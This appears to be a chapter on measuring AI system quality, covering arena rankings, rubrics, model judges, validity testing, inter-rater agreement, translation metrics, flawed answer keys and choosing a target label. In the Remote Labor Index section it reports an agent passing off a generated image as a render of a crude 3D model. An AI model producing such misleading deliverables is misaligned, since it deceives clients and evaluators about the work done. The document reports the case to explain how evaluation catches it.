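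The method makes good use of patchy data because it accounts for the strength of each system's opponents. A simple win rate would overrate a system that mostly faced weak opponents. But a single strength score per system cannot describe every pattern of preference. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two thirds of the votes. The model gives all three the same strength, so the ranking shows a tie even though every pair has a clear winner.

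The scores also measure only relative quality. In *3D GameDev Arena*, a "both bad" vote has the same effect on the ratings as a tie between two excellent games, so the table could look the same whether every system built unplayable games or superb ones. A developer can use such a ranking to choose between versions, but not to decide whether a version is good enough.

### What moves a public ranking

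LMArena, earlier called Chatbot Arena and now Arena.ai, collects votes from the public on answers to the voters' own questions. Voters tend to prefer longer answers and answers with more formatting. To separate this preference from the rest of a model's appeal, the site can add a term to the formula:

log odds that A wins = a − b + γ × (difference in style)

Here γ measures how strongly style affects the vote, and a and b become the strengths the two models would have if their answers had the same style. *RSI Arena* (2026) uses the same method, with length and three kinds of formatting as its style features. It estimated γ for length separately in two stages of voting. In one stage γ was 0.394, with a 95% interval from 0.242 to 0.559, so longer answers clearly won more often than the models' strengths would predict. In the other it was 0.169, with an interval from just below zero to 0.370,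 so the effect may have been absent. Arena.ai's own 2024 estimate was 0.249. Arena.ai has shown the style-controlled ranking by default since May 2025.

Whether the controlled ranking is fairer depends on why the longer answers win. Some are padded, but others are long because they answer more of the question, and the correction lowers the scores of both. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which studies formatting and length in votes from a French arena, warns against reading the corrected strength as pure skill. Corrected strength is the preference that remains after controlling for the features someone chose to measure. It would still include a preference for a confident tone, for example, unless tone was one of those features.

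Selective submission can move a ranking even further. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. In the paper's simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, which corresponds to winning 64% of votes against an equal. Part of such a gain can reflect a better model, since the variants may differ in quality and the company releases the best one. But when the researchers submitted identical or nearly identical variants to the real arena, they found that a company could still gain an advantage by publishing the score that chance had raised most.

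### Turning an expert's expectations into a rubric

A vote doesn't record why the voter preferred an answer, and members of the public may not be able to tell whether medical advice is sound. A rubric, or written list of weighted criteria, lets experts decide in advance what a good answer must contain. For example, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed HealthBench (2025) with 262 physicians from 60 countries, and it scores models on 5,000 health conversations against rubrics that physicians wrote.

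To see how such a score works, suppose a user writes that their 70-year-old father has had a tight chest for an hour and is sweating, and asks whether he should take an antacid and lie down. A doctor would want the answer to tell the family to get help at once, and would worry about anything that encouraged them to wait. The doctor writes these expectations down as items with points. A system then answers with three paragraphs on the causes of chest pain, says that indigestion is the most likely one, and ends by plainly advising the user to call an ambulance now.

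| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises calling an ambulance now | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Gives that advice before any explanation | +5 | No | 0 |
| Tells the user to stay with the father | +3 | No | 0 |
| Uses plain language | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Says the cause is probably indigestion | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The answer earns 4 of a possible 20 points, or 20%. Without the last item it would earn 60%. A grader needs much less medical knowledge to check these items than the doctor needed to write them. The developer can also see which parts of the answer fell short.

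A rubric covers only what its writer foresaw. If an answer met the first four criteria but also told the user to give the father a neighbour's heart tablets, it would score 100%, because no item mentions borrowed medicine. Such errors are hard to foresee. For *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues watched eight practitioners write criteria for good news headlines. One struggled because he had to define the criteria before seeing any of the headlines.

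Averages over criteria can also make work look closer to usable than it is. A commenter in Hacker News' *System Card* thread quotes Anthropic's results on a benchmark of legal tasks, where Claude Mythos 5 met 92.0% of the criteria on average but all of them on only 16.91% of the tasks. If each task had 21 criteria and the model met each one independently 92% of the time, it would meet all of them on about 17% of tasks. Unless the missed criteria are trivial, a law firm may care more about the 16.91% figure, because it would have to correct about five documents in six.

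Some benchmarks combine a rubric with pairwise comparison. AA-Briefcase, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives models tasks from long business projects with thousands of source files. The rubric covers what a grader can verify, and pairwise comparisons of the models' submissions cover how rigorous the analysis is and how professional it looks. A combined score includes all three. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists results for five models.

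| Model | Rubric criteria met | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.2% | 1800 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 66.1% | 1785 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 61.5% | 1669 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.8% | 1611 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.0% | 1569 |

Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon met almost the same share of the criteria, but their combined scores are 189 points apart. The difference must come mainly from the comparisons of analysis and presentation. A company that looked only at the rubric would see almost no difference between the two.

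### How a language model grades

Checking thousands of answers against a rubric takes people a long time, so evaluators often give the job to a model judge. They prompt it with the output and grading instructions, which may call for a mark, a choice between two answers, or a yes or no for each criterion. *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026) includes an MQM prompt that contains the original text and the translation. The judge must copy out each error word for word and label it with a category and a severity, or return an empty list if there are no errors. Ordinary software can then apply fixed weights to the list.

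Small details of this set-up matter. The prompt in *Rubric-as-Experts* tells the judge not to give the position of an error in the text. Almaghout and colleagues did ask their four judges for positions, but at least 80% of the positions did not match the words the judge had quoted, so the researchers had to search for the quoted words themselves to compare the models with people.

A judge's ratings can also depend on things unrelated to quality. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of four decades of research on language systems, lists several such biases. Model judges can rate an answer higher because of its place in the prompt or because it is long, and automatic measures built on a model can give higher scores to outputs that resemble that model's own.

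The order in which a judge sees two answers can distort win rates. Suppose system A's answers deserve to win 70% of comparisons, but in a fifth of cases the judge picks whichever answer comes first. If A always comes first, it wins 0.8 × 70% + 20%, or 76%. If A always comes second, it wins 56%. Randomising the order favours neither system, but A then wins 66%, which still understates its lead. Evaluators can instead run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the verdict stays the same. This doubles the number of judgements but shows how often position decided the verdict.

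Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct a model judge's preference for long answers or for answers like its own. Evaluators can correct for length statistically, as Arena.ai does with human votes, but in both cases some long answers deserve to win. A preference for similar outputs is harder to remove. It matters most when a developer uses a model to choose between that model's possible successors, because the judge may favour the candidate most like itself. Using another company's model avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but only a comparison with human verdicts can show whether a bias remains.

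Pan and colleagues had their judge compare pairs of outputs instead of scoring each one, partly because earlier research found that absolute scores change more than pairwise comparisons when evaluators switch judges. A team that replaces its judge mid-project may therefore see its scores rise or fall even though its product has not changed.

### Where model judges match experts

Experts don't agree with one another perfectly, so a judge can be useful without agreeing perfectly with them. A fairer standard is whether the judge agrees with experts as often as they agree among themselves. In translation, whether judges meet this standard depends on the kind of error. The table gives F1 scores from Almaghout and colleagues for Chinese-to-English and English-to-German passages, using the best of their four judges in each row.

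| Errors marked | Humans with humans | Best judge with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslations | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Omissions | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.06 |

The judges came close to human agreement on serious errors but fell well short of it on small ones. A team could reasonably use such a judge while its translations still contain many serious mistakes, but not to distinguish between two excellent systems. The models may also have seen this public test set in training.

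The researchers compared overall ESA scores across 44 combinations of language pair and text type. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the four judges, agreed with people significantly better than people agreed with each other in 8 combinations, and significantly worse in 20. The test found no clear difference in the other 16, but that does not prove that the judge did as well as people. The four models were well behind the best available in late 2026, and three ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so stronger judges may do better.

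The worst failure was in translations from English into Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of them were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, and the instructions required a score of zero for a translation in the wrong variety. The human annotators followed this rule and agreed almost completely, but the model judges gave these translations high scores because they were otherwise accurate.

A judge can also appear to beat the experts because the experts agree poorly with each other. On translations between two languages other than English, three of the four judges agreed with people better than people agreed with each other, but human agreement there was unusually low. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, two rounds of human annotation hardly agreed, while Gemini agreed with one round much better than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues suspect that something went wrong in one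 of the human rounds. Checking human annotation for such problems is a good use for a judge, even where nobody would trust it to replace the annotators.

Model judges also agree only weakly with people on more open-ended tasks. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave two fairly small models the same grading instructions that people had received, on tasks from simplifying sentences to planning trips. Agreement ranged from 0.03 to 0.33 on Kendall's correlation, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones. At 0.33, the model and the human put about two in three pairs of outputs in the same order, compared with one in two by guessing. Agreement was lowest for code suggestions, where the human rating was whether a programmer had accepted the suggestion.

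Ryan and colleagues did better by generating many possible criteria, adding existing metrics, and using fewer than 100 human ratings to weight them all. With the larger of the two models, this raised the correlation for product descriptions from 0.27 to 0.38. The gain is worthwhile for so little human effort, but such a judge would still disagree with people about many individual outputs.

On professional documents, an automatic grader can agree with human experts almost as often as the experts agree with each other. For OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, which covers tasks from a wide range of occupations, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the automatic grader fell short by about 5 percentage points. OpenAI nevertheless says that the grader cannot fully replace human experts.

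### Judging a whole piece of work

The Remote Labor Index uses none of these lists or marks for its main result. It asks whether a client would accept the work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An AI agent receives the client's brief and the input files. A human evaluator then compares the agent's work with the freelancer's and chooses one of three verdicts:

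1. The agent's work is worse, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. A client would accept it, and it is better overall than the freelancer's work.

Three evaluators judge each project independently and explain their verdicts in writing, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that receive the second or third verdict.

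Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics, but found that an agent's work, particularly in design, could satisfy the items and still fall below professional standards. Some faults are also visible only when the parts of a job are compared. For example, a house looked different from one 3D view to the next. Each picture might pass an item requiring a realistic view, but a client could not use the set. Evaluators found such inconsistencies in 14.8% of the agents' work.

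The Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale AI, describes another fault that a checklist could miss. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture, but had made it with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. A rubric could include an item to check that the picture came from the 3D model, but only if its writer anticipated the trick. An evaluator who opens the files can notice the mismatch without having anticipated it.

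A single verdict also gives no credit for work that is almost good enough, so it can hardly separate agents when nearly all of them fail nearly every project. Evaluators for the index therefore also compare agents in pairs, and these comparisons are used to calculate an Elo score, with the human freelancers fixed at 1,000. In October 2025 the agents scored between 411 and 509, and newer ones generally did better, although all the agents' automation rates were between 0.8% and 2.5%.

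Evaluators agreed on the automation verdict 94.4% of the time. High agreement was easy to reach because almost all the work was unacceptable, and evaluators who rejected everything without looking would have agreed every time. They agreed 56.9% of the time in the pairwise comparisons, where the answer was less obvious, compared with 33% by chance. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on the main verdict to fall as agents produce more complex work.

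The best automation rate has risen quickly since October 2025, when an agent called Manus reached 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety later measured 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, which corresponds to 99 of the 240 projects. Better models explain only part of the rise, because by the time of the Fable 5 result, the Center for AI Safety had also given agents more professional software, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticise the work before submission. Still, the rate measures what a client would receive, and a client would also benefit from better tools.

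Such verdicts take too much time and money to repeat for every small change to a system. An evaluator takes 11.4 minutes per project on average, so three evaluators need about 137 hours in total to judge one agent on all 240 projects. The spending limit for Fable 5 was $150 per project, or $36,000 in total. The benchmark also depends on more than 6,000 hours of freelancers' work, though the researchers paid only $41 on average for each existing sample.

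The Center for AI Safety therefore built a model judge that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the agent's work. It set the judge's threshold so that the overall acceptance rate on four earlier agents matched the human rate of 3.3%, then tried the judge on two newer models.

| Model | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the model judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
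| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human evaluators did, so it could help a developer see whether a new version had improved. But a company that relied on the judge's acceptance rate would have expected two to three times as much usable work as it got. The Center for AI Safety attributes the error to the judge's weakness at operating professional software, a weakness the graded agents share. A judge has to open the 3D project and inspect its shapes to catch the fake bathroom picture.

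## Testing whether a measure tracks the quality it stands for

The Center for AI Safety compared its model judge with human evaluators and found that the judge was too generous. But the human verdicts were measurements too, and the evaluators could have misjudged what a client would accept. Nobody can observe the target quality directly, so there is no perfect standard to check any measure against. Using a popular set of labels doesn't solve this problem because, as Wallach and colleagues point out, popularity doesn't show that anyone has validated the labels.

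In measurement theory, researchers test a measure by collecting several kinds of partial evidence. Any one kind can mislead, but a poor measure is unlikely to do well on all of them.

### Seven kinds of validity evidence

Suppose an online shop wants to measure how helpful its chatbot's answers are. Its working definition of a helpful answer is one that is correct according to the shop's policies, deals with the customer's actual problem and explains what to do next. A model judge scores each answer from 0 to 10. The table applies the seven kinds of evidence that Wallach and colleagues describe to this score.

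| Kind of validity | Question | Test of the helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the measure look reasonable? | Show service staff the criteria and some scored answers |
| Content | Does it cover the right things, and only those, and combine them sensibly? | Ask staff and customers what is missing; check whether a clear next step can make up for a wrong refund amount |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the same quality? | Compare it with ratings by experienced staff |
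| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other qualities? | Compare it with the length and politeness of the answers |
| Predictive | Does it predict related events outside the measure? | See whether customers who got low-scoring answers contact the shop again about the same problem |
| Hypothesis | Does it confirm what people already know? | See whether answers by experienced staff score higher than answers by trainees |
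| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Watch whether the chatbot starts promising refunds that the shop does not owe |

Face validity is the easiest evidence to get and the weakest, because it rests on impressions. Checking content validity takes more knowledge of the subject and includes asking whether people disagree about the concept itself. A customer may find a shop's correct refusal of a refund unhelpful, while a manager finds it ideal. The shop has to decide whose view the score should represent.

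Some results are harder to interpret than they appear in the table. Politeness and helpfulness are related, so the score should rise somewhat with politeness. If the score matches politeness almost exactly, the judge may only be detecting good manners, but no correlation at all would also be suspicious. Repeat contacts are ambiguous too, since a customer who doesn't write again may have solved the problem or given up.

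A failed test also does not show whether the working definition or the instrument is at fault. If low scores do not predict repeat contacts, the shop can ask experienced staff to score the same answers on the same three criteria. If the staff's scores predict repeat contacts, the definition is probably sound and the judge is applying it badly. If the staff's scores don't predict them either, the definition may leave out something important, such as whether customers can find the form that the answer mentions.

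Developers often rely on one comparison with a labelled data set, which Wallach and colleagues consider too narrow. Only about half of the papers in Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks gave any evidence of validity. Such evidence applies only to the use and cases that the developers tested. A score that works for questions about deliveries may not work for complaints about staff, so the shop would have to test it again.

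### Agreement beyond chance

Comparing a score with human ratings is useful only if the ratings are reasonably consistent. Suppose two experienced staff members, Ana and Ben, independently judge 100 of the chatbot's answers.

| | Ben: helpful | Ben: not helpful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: helpful | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Ana: not helpful | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers, which sounds good. But each calls 80% of the answers helpful, so they would often agree even if they judged at random at those rates. They would both say "helpful" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both say "not helpful" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, a total of 68%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

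κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The low value reflects a real problem, because Ben agrees with Ana on only 10 of the 20 answers she considers unhelpful, and those are the answers the shop most needs to find. If each had called half of the answers helpful, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60. The same kappa can mean different things in different sets of answers, so no single pass mark suits every task.

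Raters can also agree with each other and still be wrong. If Ana and Ben both count any apology as help, their kappa may be high even if the customers' problems remain unsolved.

*Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Tencent on its translation models, shows how far consistency and accuracy can diverge. Ten professional annotators scored 651 translations from 0 to 100, and TransRubric, Tencent's model-based judge, scored each translation ten times. Scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points across the annotators and 3.3 across the judge's ten attempts. But the judge's preference between two translations matched a standard set by experts 59.9% of the time, compared with 54.7% for the average annotator, and three of the ten annotators did better than the judge.

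The consistency comparison also favours the judge, because ten runs of one judge share tendencies that ten different people do not. The annotators may have an advantage on accuracy, because the experts set their standard by revising the annotators' own scores.

An answer full of technical detail may help one customer and confuse another, so some disagreement about quality isn't error. Dhar and colleagues describe research that keeps such differences in the evaluation instead of averaging them into a single correct label.

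### When noisy ratings hide a good measure

Inconsistent ratings make a measure look worse than it is. Researchers often test a measure by its correlation with human ratings, which is 1 when the two rise and fall together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. For this purpose, reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that does not come from random error. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the effect in 1904:

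observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the measure × reliability of the ratings)

Suppose the helpfulness score has a true correlation of 0.9 with what the staff are trying to judge. The score's reliability is 0.9, and the reliability of a single person's ratings is 0.5. The shop will then observe a correlation of 0.9 × √(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.60. Even a perfect measure could not have a correlation above √0.5, or about 0.71, with these ratings.

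The shop could wrongly conclude that it needs a better judge when it needs more reliable ratings. If four people rated each answer and their errors were independent, the reliability of their average would be 0.8, and the observed correlation would rise to 0.76. METR made a similar allowance for inconsistent reviewers when it adjusted its merge rates.

The formula assumes that the errors are random and unrelated. If the judge and the staff both overrate long answers, their shared error raises the observed correlation, and correcting for noise would exaggerate the judge's validity further. A low correlation can come from noisy ratings or from a bad measure. To distinguish between them, the shop has to estimate how reliable the ratings are, which requires more than one rating for at least some of the answers.

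### How translation researchers test their metrics

The most systematic tests of this kind come from machine translation. Each year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) collects human ratings of translations from many systems and checks how well automatic metrics reproduce them. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems for each.

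Translation metrics can be tested separately on two abilities, ranking whole systems and ranking different translations of a single passage. A metric can be good at ranking systems and poor at ranking single translations because random errors cancel out over many passages. Suppose system A's translation is 5 points better than system B's on every passage, and the metric's score for each translation has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 15 points. On one passage, the metric will score A higher only about 59% of the time. A's average score over 400 passages will almost always be higher than B's.

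Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as people overstating their heights on dating websites, and tuning a system to raise a particular metric can create such a bias. Lavie and colleagues examined this problem by recalculating the results for a selection of systems. The system-level score of COMET22, a version of COMET, rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while the score of chrF, which counts shared runs of characters, hardly changed.

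To test a metric on whole systems, the researchers compare how much confidence the human ratings and the metric's scores each give that one system is better than another. A metric loses credit if its scores show a clear win where the human ratings show a narrow one. To test it on single passages, they count how often the metric puts two translations in the same order as the human rater, or scores them as equal when the rater did. They compare only translations of the same passage, so a metric gets no credit for giving lower scores to passages that are hard to translate. The table gives averages for the 14 language pairs that had reference translations.

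| Metric | How it works | Ranking systems | Ranking translations of a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Model judge without a reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Reasoning model with a reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | Model judge without a reference | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Compares meaning with a reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Counts runs of characters shared with a reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
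| BLEU | Counts runs of words shared with a reference | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET22 | Learned metric with a reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | Control that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel-src | Control that sees only the original text | 0.509 | 0.193 |

GPT-4.1 was the best metric for ranking translation systems, but on single passages it did worse than BLEU and fell just below Sentinel-cand, a control metric that is given only the translation. Sentinel-cand can therefore detect clumsy writing but not a fluent mistranslation. A team could have used GPT-4.1 to choose between two translation systems, but it would have been a poor way to pick out individual translations for correction.

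Sentinel-src gives every translation of a passage the same score, so its result of 0.193 is the share of pairs that the human rater scored as equal.

A reference seems to help most with single passages. Without a reference, TASER scored 0.833 for systems and 0.499 for passages. Adding one raised the passage score by 0.05 and the system score by 0.013.

Lavie and colleagues were surprised that simple metrics did so well on single passages, and they have no firm explanation. They had deliberately chosen difficult texts, and the passages were longer and fewer than in previous years. The main results also use only one person's ratings, because the second set arrived too late. Noise in those ratings probably lowered every metric's score, but it doesn't obviously explain why the model judges scored below the simple metrics.

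Newer judges did better in 2026. *Hy-MT3* reproduces WMT results, averaged over eight translation directions, in which Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.924 for systems and 0.736 for single passages, compared with 0.890 and 0.601 for chrF. The passage scores are not comparable with those from 2025 because WMT had changed its passage measure to one that also takes into account the size of differences in quality.

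*In the Blind* (2026), which reanalyses the 2026 human ratings, finds that only 19.2% of the combinations of passage and system had more than one annotation. For the rest, researchers cannot tell from the ratings alone whether a strange score reflects a bad translation or an unusual rater.

A metric can also become less valid as systems improve, because one that separates bad systems from good ones may not separate two excellent ones. The Canadian company Cohere found in a human evaluation that WMT's 2024 test set was nearly solved for widely used languages. Its report, *North Small Translate* (2026), says that real errors there are becoming so rare that differences in xCOMET, another learned metric, depend more on which words the metric tends to score higher.

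### Damaging an output on purpose

A tester can also check a measure by changing an output and seeing how the score responds, which doesn't require people to rate each output. The change should either clearly make the output worse or make no difference to its quality. If a chatbot correctly answers, "You can return the lamp within 30 days," changing 30 to 300 should lower the score. Rewording the answer as "You have 30 days to return the lamp" should leave the score about the same.

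Ryan and colleagues used this method in December 2025 to test AutoMetrics, their tool for building a measure out of weighted criteria. They used a language model to devise ways of making outputs worse, and a fixed set of harmless changes such as replacing words with synonyms. They then calculated two numbers:

sensitivity = share of damaged outputs that score lower than the original

stability = 1 − average size of the change in score after a harmless edit

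A measure needs both sensitivity and stability. One that gave every output the same score would be perfectly stable but have no sensitivity, while random scores would have a sensitivity of about 50%. The measures AutoMetrics built detected the damage in 81.0% to 97.8% of cases, depending on the task. They were also more stable than the random baseline on all three tasks tested: simplifying sentences, chatting and planning trips.

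Sensitivity counts any drop in score, however small. A judge that took off 0.1 points for the 300-day error and 2 points for a spelling mistake would pass the test for both. The shop should therefore also check that worse errors lower the score more. Staff may also need to write some of the damaged answers, because a language model may mostly produce errors that language models can detect.

A measure that detects deliberately damaged outputs may still disagree with people about ordinary ones. On travel plans, the correlation between AutoMetrics and human ratings was 0.365 with the larger of two models and −0.034 with the smaller one. The smaller model's result varied so much between runs that the true correlation could be modestly positive or negative. The human raters may have been comparing two reasonable plans, which is harder than spotting a damaged one.

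The paper's main claim, that AutoMetrics agreed with people up to 33.4% better than a plain model judge, also does not match the paper's results. The claim refers to the task of writing product descriptions, where the figures imply a gain of about 40% with the larger model and more than 100% with the smaller one. The plain judge's results have wide margins of error, so any exact percentage is doubtful.

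In a more demanding test, Ryan and colleagues used AutoMetrics to improve an AI agent that helps airline customers, then checked how many tasks the agent completed. Its success rate on 25 new tasks rose from 60% to 72%, compared with 68% when they improved the agent using the true success signal. The difference between 72% and 68% is well within the margin of error. This is useful evidence for the measure, because improving the score also improved the outcome it stood for. But the researchers had built the measure from true results on 25 similar tasks, so the test does not show that it would work where nobody can observe success.

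Other researchers collect difficult cases in "challenge sets". Those submitted to WMT in 2025 showed that translation metrics could still give good scores to fluent text that had little to do with the original. The metrics also had systematic gender biases, and their scores matched human judgments poorly for languages with little training data. An average over ordinary texts could easily hide these faults.

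### When the answer key is wrong

All these comparisons are harder to interpret when the supposedly correct answers contain mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from experts in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. Each has a definite answer, usually a number that is hard to guess, so scoring should have been easy.

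The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50. The researchers had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong because the experts' own solutions contained subtle errors. They found the errors when they looked more closely and consulted the experts, who then corrected them. Chandra and colleagues do not say how many answers were affected, but if it was four, Astra would have scored 90% instead of 98% without the corrections.

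They also found that two problems did not fully specify their conventions, so they changed the answer key to accept the alternatives agents had used. Each agent attempted the full set only once per condition, so its score could change by a few points on another attempt.

An answer key can be accurate enough to test weak systems but not strong ones. Suppose 10% of the key's answers are wrong. A system that gets half of the problems wrong, independently of the key's errors, will disagree with the key on about 55% of them and be right in only about one in eleven of those cases. A system that gets 2% wrong will disagree with the key on about 12% and be right in about five out of six of those cases, so a disagreement is more likely to mean that the key is wrong than that the system is.

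A larger audit found this pattern in older physics benchmarks. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to review questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. On four benchmarks there were 250 such questions:

- In 143 cases the question or its reference answer was faulty.
- In 95 cases the model was right, but the grader failed to recognise its answer.
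- In 12 cases the model had made a mistake.

Some of the grading errors were elementary. In a problem about the tension in a rope, the model's answer was P/(3√6) and the answer key had √6P/18. These are equal, but the automatic grader gave the model no credit.

On these four benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only answers that had been marked wrong, so they could find points the model had unfairly lost but not points it had unfairly gained. Ansari and colleagues also removed the faulty questions before calculating new scores. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, this left 116 of 202 questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Because the two scores cover different sets of questions, the increase is not due only to corrected grading.

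A fairer audit would also include a random sample of the answers the grader accepted. This matters a great deal for yes-or-no questions, but less in TheoPhysEval, where a wrong answer would rarely match the key by luck.

### How much evidence is enough

Wallach and colleagues ask for stronger evidence where more is at stake, but otherwise set no standard for how much is enough. They want every measurement to come with a clear description of the working definition, the instrument and how its developers tested its validity.

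Suppose the shop only wants to choose between two drafts of its chatbot's instructions, and staff still read each answer before sending it. A mistake would do little harm, and somebody would probably notice it. The shop could ask staff to look over the criteria, have two people rate about 80 answers, and test the judge on a few dozen damaged ones. Ryan and colleagues found that AutoMetrics gained little from more than about 80 ratings. That number is enough for a rough check. If the correlation between the judge's scores and the ratings is 0.60, the 95% interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.72, so the judge is clearly tracking something the staff care about.

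A pharmacy would need much more evidence before using a similar judge to decide whether its chatbot can answer questions about medicines without human review. An overall correlation is a poor guide to how the judge handles rare, dangerous answers, so pharmacists would have to write such answers and check that the judge catches them. If it catches all 30 dangerous answers in a test, it could still miss up to about 10% of dangerous answers in general, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 1%, it would have to catch all of about 300, and these would have to resemble the dangerous answers the chatbot might give.

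The pharmacy would also need to check the judge separately for each language and type of customer, and compare the judge's scores with what happens to customers in a supervised trial. It should repeat at least some of these tests whenever it changes the chatbot or the judge. Ryan and colleagues found that measures built with one language model worked less well when run with another, so even switching to a better judge could invalidate the earlier test results.

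## How a measure chosen early shapes the system and the verdict on it

Developers usually have to choose a measure before they have much evidence that it is valid. By the time they have it, they have gathered data to suit the measure, discarded versions that scored badly and perhaps promised a customer a certain score. A flaw in the measure is then hard to correct. It can also be hard to notice, because most of what people know about the system comes from the same measure.

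### Defining the label

A team that builds a predictive system first has to decide what it should predict. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) draws on six months of observation inside a corporate data science team. One client business collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to buy a car, sold those details to dealers as sales leads, and wanted to sell better leads. The team would ideally have predicted which people a dealer would agree to finance, but it lacked good enough records of dealers' decisions, so it turned to predicting whether a person's credit score was above a certain level. The definition of a good lead came out of negotiations over what data the team could get and what the business would accept. The people involved rarely discussed whether a different target would be fairer.

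Austria's public employment service, the AMS, made a similar choice for the system it announced in October 2018, known as AMAS or "the AMS algorithm". *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs the system's design from technical papers, official reports and the service's answers to inquiries. The system estimated each person's chance of finding unsubsidised work and suggested which of three groups to place them in.

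| Group | Rule | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| A | More than a 66% chance of at least 90 days' work within 7 months | Less, because these people would probably find work anyway |
| B | Everyone else | The most |
| C | Less than a 25% chance of at least 180 days' work within 24 months | Less from the AMS itself, and referral to an outside organisation |

The label produces some odd results. Someone who takes a 90-day seasonal job straight away and then loses it counts as a short-term success, while someone who finds a permanent job five months after registering counts as a failure, because only about 60 days of the seven months remain. The AMS chose both the 90-day threshold and the seven-month period, and Austria's Ombudsman Board criticised the lack of any explanation for them.

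As far as Allhutter and colleagues could establish, the AMS collected no new data for the system. It used information job seekers had already given it and records held by the social security institutions. Such data show when a person was employed, which is all the label requires, but not whether a job suited the person or whether a training course helped them get it. Hauer and colleagues warn against using data because they are available rather than because they are the most appropriate.

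The law also allowed the AMS to collect data on how employers recruit, but the model didn't use any. Almost every variable described the job seeker, so an employer's reluctance to hire women could only show up as a lower score for being a woman. The AMS left out social skills because they were hard to capture in data, yet it reduced health to a yes-or-no variable. Later evaluators who use the same records lack the same information.

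### Choosing the version with the best score

Once the label and data are set, developers try many versions of a system and keep the one that scores best. That version's score will normally overstate its quality, even if the measure is right on average and nobody tries to cheat.

Suppose a version's score M is its true quality Q plus an error e:

M = Q + e

Suppose also that Q and e are independent and that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and the same variance. If a version scores 3, Q and e each account for half of that score on average, because they have the same distribution. The version's expected quality is therefore 1.5.

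If the variances differ, the expected quality of a version with score m is

E[Q | M = m] = m × var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(e))

The fraction is the measure's reliability. At a reliability of 0.9, a version that scores 3 has an expected quality of 2.7.

Trying more versions raises the winner's quality but also widens the gap between its quality and its score. The table gives averages for when both variances are 1.

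| Versions tried | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Quality of the best version available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

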